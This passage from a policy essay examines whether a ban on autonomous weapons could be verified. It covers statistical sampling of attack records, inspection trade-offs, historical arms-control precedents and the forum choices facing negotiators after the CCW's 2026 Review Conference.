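| 10% | 81,974 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 8,197 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 820 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of attacks. Checking 230 records gives about the same chance of finding a 1 per cent violation rate whether the army made 10,000 attacks or a million. If each record takes half an hour to review, one analyst could finish 230 in about three weeks and 2,302 in most of a year. Deterrence takes even less work, because a 50 per cent chance of exposure requires less than a third as many records as a 90 per cent chance.

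Isolated violations are harder to find by random sampling. If only eight of the 819,737 attacks were illegal, the organisation would need to check about 205,000 records, a quarter of the total, for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. It would do better to rely on the other part of Altmann's scheme, requests for the records of suspicious attacks.

The calculation assumes that the records are complete, that the sample is random and that inspectors recognise every violation they see. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. A sample of the records would miss attacks by unregistered drones, and an army can blame shelling for missing records. If an honest army loses 2 per cent of its records, it will be unable to produce four or five of the 230 in a sample. An army that broke the rule in 1 per cent of its attacks could claim to have lost the records of those attacks, and its losses would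 look no worse than the honest army's.

The sample is random only if the organisation draws it after the army has handed over its hashes and the army cannot predict the draw. It is harder to guarantee that inspectors will recognise the violations in the sample. If they recognise only half, they need 460 records instead of 230 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation when 1 per cent of records contain one. They may recognise even fewer where an operator approved a machine's choice in two seconds, because it is unclear whether such a record shows a violation.

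### False accusations

Checking more records also raises the chance of a false alarm against an honest army. Suppose that one lawful record in 100 looks like a breach, perhaps because a clock drifted or a file was damaged. An honest army that hands over 230 records then has a 90 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require an error rate under about one in 4,500.

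The organisation could allow for this by acting only when it finds, say, ten suspicious records among 230. An honest army would produce two or three and almost never reach ten. An army that broke the rule in 10 per cent of its attacks would produce about 25 and almost always be caught, but one that broke it in 1 per cent would produce only four or five and usually escape detection. A second check, such as restoring a damaged file from a backup, would help to separate errors from breaches without raising the threshold.

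A false accusation can lead to war, as it did in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end them. UN inspectors had been given almost unlimited legal powers. Ifft recalls the trouble caused by "Curveball", an informant whose story was false, and how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large. It would be harder still to convince a suspicious government that an army had no hidden targeting software.

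### When inspection reveals too much

Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing left to hide. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. They see this as an example of a general trade-off. Inspections have to reveal enough about a state for others to trust that it is complying, but the same information may help them attack it.

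Their model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches. The state that might arm will keep to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it. S is the total value that the deal saves the two states, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than after punishment. k is the cost of the attempt, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left-hand side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

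The faster or more valuable the cheating, the closer the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough for a deal. But more inspection usually does reveal something useful, and above a certain level the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. No deal is possible when deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

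The model is too optimistic about a ban on autonomous weapons because it assumes that there are no false alarms and that everyone knows about a new weapon as soon as a state succeeds in building it. New software doesn't change how a drone looks, so a state that cheated successfully might go undetected until it attacked. Deterrence would then depend almost entirely on the chance of catching the state while it was still developing the weapon.

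The model fits history fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count, but failed to agree on broader limits that required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in Iraq and in the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the last two centuries. But they did not choose these cases at random, and other causes may have contributed to each failure.

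The record scheme eases the trade-off by delaying disclosure, but the delay also means it cannot warn of a surprise attack. Inspecting only a drone's firing controller reveals less than reading all the software but leaves more ways to cheat.

Better technology may not make the choice easier. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a state agreed to share it. The state may then share less, which leaves more doubt and may lead its rivals to demand more access. Daley wrote about agreements on training large AI models, but a stolen list of attack times would carry a similar risk.

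### The argument over "unverifiable" weapons

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an official advisory body, judged arms control for autonomous weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report. It reasoned that inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, which states would refuse. A weaker version of this view is still held by government scientists such as Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory but wrote in a personal capacity in 2026.

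Altmann agrees with the commission about inspections in advance but argues that checking records afterwards gives "an adequate degree of certainty". They disagree less about the technology than about how soon the evidence is needed. The record scheme produces evidence only when an army attacks. In peacetime, when a neighbour most needs a warning, it would not show what software a state had in storage.

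Gubrud expected national intelligence services to fill this gap by detecting any prohibited activity large enough to threaten another state. That was reasonable for large autonomous aircraft, which need factories, bases and trials, but much less so for small drones that an army already owns in large numbers. For those drones, Altmann's scheme has a good chance of exposing repeated violations in war but would do very little to protect against a sudden one.

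Verification was only one of the commission's objections. It expected any promises from Russia or China to be empty. It also feared that a treaty would mainly bind law-abiding countries and would divide the United States from its allies. Solving the technical problem of verification would weaken these objections but not remove them. The commission was open to rules on specific technologies once states could verify compliance.

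Governments have sometimes used verification as an excuse to avoid a ban. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, another chapter of Krass's book, cites the American negotiator Gerard Smith on the nuclear talks of around 1970. President Nixon had ordered Smith's team to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept.

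Even governments that want an agreement may disagree about how much verification is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, so no instrument could have determined the right one. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal because those were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

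The commission itself wanted the United States, Russia and China to declare that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify such pledges, but the commission wrote that they "could still be stabilizing". This is not necessarily inconsistent, because most leaders have little wish to let a machine start a nuclear war and would have little reason to break the promise as long as they believed the others felt the same. Armies that want drones to work through jamming have a much stronger reason to cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons.

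### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a ban without strong verification often point to blinding lasers. A 1995 protocol to the CCW forbids parties to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol does not provide for inspections or reports, yet in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) wrote that she knew of no party that had violated it and no state that had used such a laser in war. In *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch presented the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies adopted them.

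Crootof, the legal scholar who proposed making states pay for harm caused by autonomous weapons, thinks the comparison fails. She drew on her own historical study and one by Sean Watts to list 12 conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. They include a clear and narrow scope, other ways to achieve the same military aim, and violations that outsiders can identify. Blinding lasers met many of the conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could still use lasers to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily or to aim weapons.

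In her view, public campaigning was the only condition that clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can react faster than people and go where people would not survive, so armies have no close substitute for them. The weapons can also be used against lawful targets without causing unnecessary suffering. Violations would be hard to identify because autonomy is hidden inside the machine.

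Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons could transform warfare and that blinding lasers would not have, and argued that this made an early ban more urgent. I agree, but it also makes governments less willing to give the weapons up. The laser protocol is evidence that states will respect an unverified rule when they do not much want the weapon, which makes it a weak precedent for autonomous weapons. It is an even weaker precedent for banning a whole category of weapon, because it does not forbid states to make or own blinding lasers.

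A ban doesn't have to meet every condition on Crootof's list. Governments banned anti-personnel mines even though armies had used them for decades and many still considered them useful. The list is more helpful for comparing possible bans. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons, and armies could still attack soldiers with remotely operated drones. The narrower ban would therefore do better on two of the conditions, although violations would be just as hard to identify.

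### Treaties without oversight

Many arms agreements have had no verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. They ranked independent checks on compliance highest, followed by states' own reports and then consultation between the parties. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, had no oversight. The Mine Ban Treaty relies in practice on self-reporting, the second-strongest form.

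These figures show that states often accept unverified promises, but not how well they keep them. Governments may leave out inspections mainly where they expect little cheating, as with blinding lasers, so simply comparing the success rates of agreements with and without inspections would be misleading. Wan and colleagues also report that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They attribute the earlier agreements to a brief period when rivals felt vulnerable and trusted each other enough to accept inspectors.

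In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that rivals that relied on informal understandings before an agreement tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception choose intensive verification. If that pattern holds, the United States, Russia and China would probably want intensive checks on autonomous weapons, which are the hardest kind to carry out on this technology.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the main example of why a ban shouldn't rely on promises. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined and secretly kept making the weapons. The clearest sign of this to outsiders came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby.

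Accidents and informers exposed other secret programmes too. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, according to Ifft, and much of Iraq's biological programme became known only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Hidden targeting software would not cause a poisoning that exposed it, but the engineers employed to write and test it might talk. Ifft recommends that states make treaty violations a crime in their own law, partly so that employees recognise and report them. Such laws cost little and reveal no military secrets, though they offer little protection to whistleblowers in a dictatorship.

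Much of the equipment needed for autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, as it does for biological weapons. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that inspectors checking which one it makes might learn valuable trade secrets. These problems, along with disputes over export controls and defensive research, helped defeat an attempt to add a verification protocol to the biological weapons treaty. Wan and colleagues write that major powers blocked the protocol in 2001 and now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

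The nuclear record gives some support for starting with a weak system. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, and that each had replaced a weaker system. International inspectors gained much greater powers after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite earlier inspections. A treaty on autonomous weapons could begin with declarations and a trial of attack records, then add inspections as the methods improved. But nuclear inspectors already had an organisation and a right of access to build on, whereas the biological weapons treaty had neither when its parties tried to strengthen it. Negotiators who accept light verification at first would therefore be wise to create the organisation in the original treaty and let a majority of parties extend its powers, so that one government could not block the change.

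## Choosing where to negotiate

Where governments negotiate a treaty largely determines its rules, including whether a majority can strengthen its inspections later. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, can block a text. Governments can avoid the veto by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, but it will bind only the states that join.

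In November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Supporters of a treaty now have to choose between waiting for the result and starting new negotiations elsewhere.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

In October 1996, five months after CCW members agreed on restrictions on mines, Canada hosted 50 governments that wanted to go further. On the last day of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to sign a total ban by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the draft, and governments worked on it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels over the following months.

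In Brussels, 97 governments signed a declaration supporting a total ban. Only governments that endorsed it could take a full part in the final negotiation in Oslo, though others could watch. Delegates in Oslo therefore argued about the terms of a ban, not whether to have one. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines could attend and speak but not vote.

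The United States endorsed the declaration but came to Oslo with conditions. It wanted to keep using mines in South Korea, delay some obligations for nine years and exempt its mixed mine canisters. It could have held up the treaty in the CCW until it got its way, but in Oslo it needed the support of other governments, and too few gave it. On 17 September 1997 President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

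Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after the CCW's November 2006 Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them. The United States stayed away from the Norwegian-led talks, but its allies attended, and some of them insisted on Article 21, the clause on joint operations.

| | Ottawa Process (mines) | Oslo Process (cluster munitions) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 |
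| Goal | Total ban | Ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians |
| Deadline | End of 1997 | End of 2008 |
| Final negotiation | Oslo, 1–18 September 1997 | Dublin, 19–30 May 2008 |
| If consensus failed | Two-thirds majority | Two-thirds majority |
| Time from launch to adoption | Just over 11 months | 15 months |
| States that signed at the opening ceremony | 122 | 94 |

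Neither conference had to vote on its final text. But the possibility of losing a vote gives a delegation a reason to compromise rather than wait, as it could with a veto.

The same speed and freedom shaped the mine treaty's compliance checks. In Bonn in April 1997, some governments wanted detailed verification, while others saw the treaty mainly as a humanitarian rule that did not need it. They compromised on the fact-finding missions in Article 8. Because Russia and China were absent, negotiators did not have to design inspections strict enough for military rivals, which would probably have taken far longer than a year.

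The CCW kept working on cluster munitions after 2008, and by 2011 it had a draft protocol that would have banned those made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States supported the draft, but about 50 governments, many of them parties to the new treaty, objected that it would give legal cover to weapons the treaty had just banned. The draft failed, and no treaty specifically limits the cluster munitions held by the largest owners. It is still debatable whether a weak protocol would have been better than none, since most of the old stock it covered was due for disposal anyway.

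### What governments wanted in 2026

The GGE's consensus report of 4 September 2026 recommended that the Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and then decide, again by consensus, how to continue the work. A United Nations transcript records what governments wanted when a preparatory committee met the following week. The table combines the transcript with EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) and a campaign paper, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

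| Government or group | What it wanted next | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A new mandate for the GGE as a forum for discussion | Existing law is enough |
| United States | Several years of work, with more meetings and expert subgroups | Non-binding |
| China | A mandate that every party can accept | Left open |
| India | Time for further deliberation | Left open |
| Britain | A mandate with broad support that builds on the report | Left open |
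| France | Preferably negotiations, but ready to compromise | Left open |
| European Union | An "ambitious negotiating mandate" | Left open |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations | Binding |
| ICRC | Negotiations on a new CCW protocol | Binding |
| Stop Killer Robots | Negotiations lasting one year, in any forum | Binding |

The differences within Europe matter because a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would need European members with arms industries. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle anything the GGE had left open. Germany called the September report an excellent result given how far apart governments had been, and looked forward to working on a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it would be legally binding. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument, but both it and Norway would accept one that combined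 binding and political commitments.

In September, even strong supporters of a treaty preferred to stay in the CCW. South Africa, whose ambassador had chaired the Oslo negotiations of 1997, asked for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the subject to another forum would deepen divisions.

The US request for more time was partly reasonable. The US delegation argued that drafting an instrument would take more detailed legal and technical work than the GGE had done, and it proposed subgroups for particular problems. Verification would be an obvious subject for a subgroup, since the consensus report contains no scheme for checking compliance. But diplomats had already discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and extra time also suits a government that does not want a binding treaty.

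No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, decides by majority, and in 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia against. The committee voted on the subject again in October 2026, a few weeks before the Review Conference. The ICRC (2026) had asked governments to use a resolution there to stress how urgent negotiations were. Such resolutions put political pressure on the minority but do not bind it.

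### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the first day of the Geneva conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. A British advocacy group cited by EconoTimes said this pushed the talks into an informal format. In Oslo in 1997, the conference's rules allowed campaigners to attend, and no single government could have removed them.

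By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Under the two-thirds rule of Oslo and Dublin, 86 of the CCW's 128 parties would have been enough to adopt a text if all of them had voted. The 98 may include some states outside the CCW, but the majority was clearly large. Under the consensus rule it had to keep making concessions, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced draft by draft:

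1. Early in the week, most governments backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in square brackets, the mark for disputed text. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. It would mostly have restated existing law.
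4. During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that favours a treaty, and much of this happened behind closed doors, but other accounts agree on the outcome. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, also called it "premature" to develop restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes, citing the Associated Press.

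The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Both descriptions are accurate. For the first time, the CCW's parties have instructed diplomats to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, whereas the GGE's earlier task was to list possible elements of one. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" may make little practical difference, because delegates will argue over wording either way. The instrument's undecided legal status matters more. The parties must adopt the result by consensus, so a government that dislikes a binding text can block it in 2028, just as it could in 2026, and Russia and the United States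 have little reason to compromise in the meantime.

A state also doesn't need a veto in the CCW to protect itself, because each party must accept at least two of the convention's protocols but can decline the rest. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join it. Instead it blocked the negotiations, which stopped states that wanted the rule from making it in the CCW.

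### Majority routes within the United Nations

Governments that give up on consensus can use Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama raised in September, instead of copying the Ottawa Process. The article lets any party propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority (currently 65 parties) agrees, he must call a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, one more than necessary. But a government that supports negotiations by consensus may not support forcing negotiations on the United States and Russia.

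A majority can start talks under Article 8, but a minority could still argue that it has the right to block the result. The conference has to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

The General Assembly offers a more reliable way around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, while Russia and China abstained. All three had helped shape the text because they expected it to need their consent.

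The same result is harder to get when the states that own most of the weapons oppose any treaty at all. In 2017 the General Assembly hosted negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states voted for it. No nuclear-armed state took part, and none has joined. A vote on autonomous weapons in 2028 would probably resemble the arms trade case only if the CCW talks had by then produced a text that the United States or China could accept.

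### The case for an outside treaty

Supporters of leaving the CCW argue that a clear rule can influence states that never sign it. Textron, the American maker of the CBU-105 cluster bomb, stopped producing it in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that had made foreign sales hard to get approved. The United States had not joined the cluster munition treaty, and no law required Textron to stop. But the US government has since bought cluster munitions from an Israeli company, so the pressure on Textron did not permanently change American policy.

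An outside treaty could also put pressure on suppliers. If Germany joined and the treaty banned assistance, German companies could not make prohibited drones for the army of a state that had not joined. The effect would depend on which states joined. A United Nations (2025) working paper lists 44 states behind a joint statement on the GGE's text, which they considered a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots. They include France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, which have large arms industries, so a treaty among them would affect real weapons. But many drones in the war in Ukraine rely on Chinese parts, which a European embargo would not affect.

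Negotiators outside the CCW could also write broader rules. Stop Killer Robots (2022) points out that some governments in the CCW insist on discussing only humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. A separate treaty could also draw on human rights law and cover the police. It could ban weapons that target people, which the consensus report does not do. It could have a deadline that no opponent could extend.

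### The case against it

Singapore raised the main objection in September. It shares the hope for binding rules but thinks a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. This is a greater problem than it was for landmines. Dozens of countries had made mines, and many of the people injured by them lived in countries that joined the ban, so the treaty could fund clearance and stop new use there without Russia or the United States. Armies are using the most advanced drones on a large scale in the war in Ukraine, and an outside treaty would not restrain Russia or Ukraine unless they joined it.

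European governments also have reason to hesitate. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine treaty, the cluster munition treaty or both because Russia was not bound. Of the five, only Finland is among the 44 states in the working paper. It may be willing to support a rule negotiated with Russia's participation, but not one that would bind Finland and not Russia. Several of the 44 might support negotiations on an outside treaty and then not ratify it if their likely enemies were free to use the weapons it banned.

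Defenders of the CCW add that having two sets of rules could weaken both. India warned against parallel mandates, and South Korea wanted all the major states in one process. Parties to the stricter cluster munition treaty helped defeat a weaker CCW protocol in 2011, which gives this objection some support. But the objection depends on the CCW otherwise producing rules worth protecting. If its talks end in 2028 with a voluntary document, a separate treaty will have done little harm. Opening talks on one in 2027 would be riskier, because Russia and the United States could use them as a reason to stop cooperating in the CCW.

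The Ottawa Process began only after the CCW had produced a result that many governments thought too weak. A government that wanted to repeat that process could stay in the Geneva talks for the next two years while drafting a text and looking for states to join. But armies will meanwhile go on buying autonomous weapons, and may be less willing to give them up afterwards.

### What each forum could verify

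In a consensus forum, the states that other governments most want to inspect have to agree to the inspections. The 2026 talks suggest how far they would go. The United States proposed "voluntary exchanges" in which states would describe how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building and transparency measure. India suggested something similar. Such exchanges might reveal useful differences in how armies supervise their weapons, but each government would choose what to disclose.

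The September report also omits traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to attack its target, which verification would need. Brazil said every earlier version of the text had mentioned it and regretted its removal, as did Norway, Ireland and Mexico. Altmann's scheme of attack records is a detailed form of traceability with outside inspectors added. Governments that would not accept the word in a non-binding document are unlikely to accept recorders on their weapons. A CCW instrument would therefore probably rely on national reports and consultations, as the CCW's 1996 mine protocol does, though it might at least oblige the United States, Russia and China to report.

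Willing states negotiating outside the CCW could agree on far more. They could set up an organisation, fit glass-box recorders to their consoles and larger drones, and let a majority add inspections later. But nobody could inspect a state's drones or demand its records without its consent. The system would mainly check France, Germany and their partners, which have little reason to fear one another's drones. The parties would still learn whether the recorders work, and could show the results to governments that call verification impossible.

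For states that did not join the treaty, investigators would have only wreckage, witnesses and intelligence, which seldom show whether a drone chose its own target. Stigma depends partly on clear evidence of use, so a ban on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the existing forum would probably influence non-members less than the mine ban did. However, non-members would have less reason to hide their autonomous weapons than members that cheat, and some might openly advertise them.

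Parties could extend the checks to non-members by agreeing to sell drones and guidance modules only to buyers that install the recorders and hand over the hashes. A buyer with no other supplier might accept these terms. The United States, Russia and China make their own weapons and would not need to, and other buyers could buy from China.

Rivals could also negotiate directly. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. "Involved" could mean that a human approves each target or only that a commander launches the drones, so outsiders cannot tell what would break the promise. If the two governments put the agreement in writing, they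 could test Altmann's records between themselves without the consent of the other 126 CCW parties.
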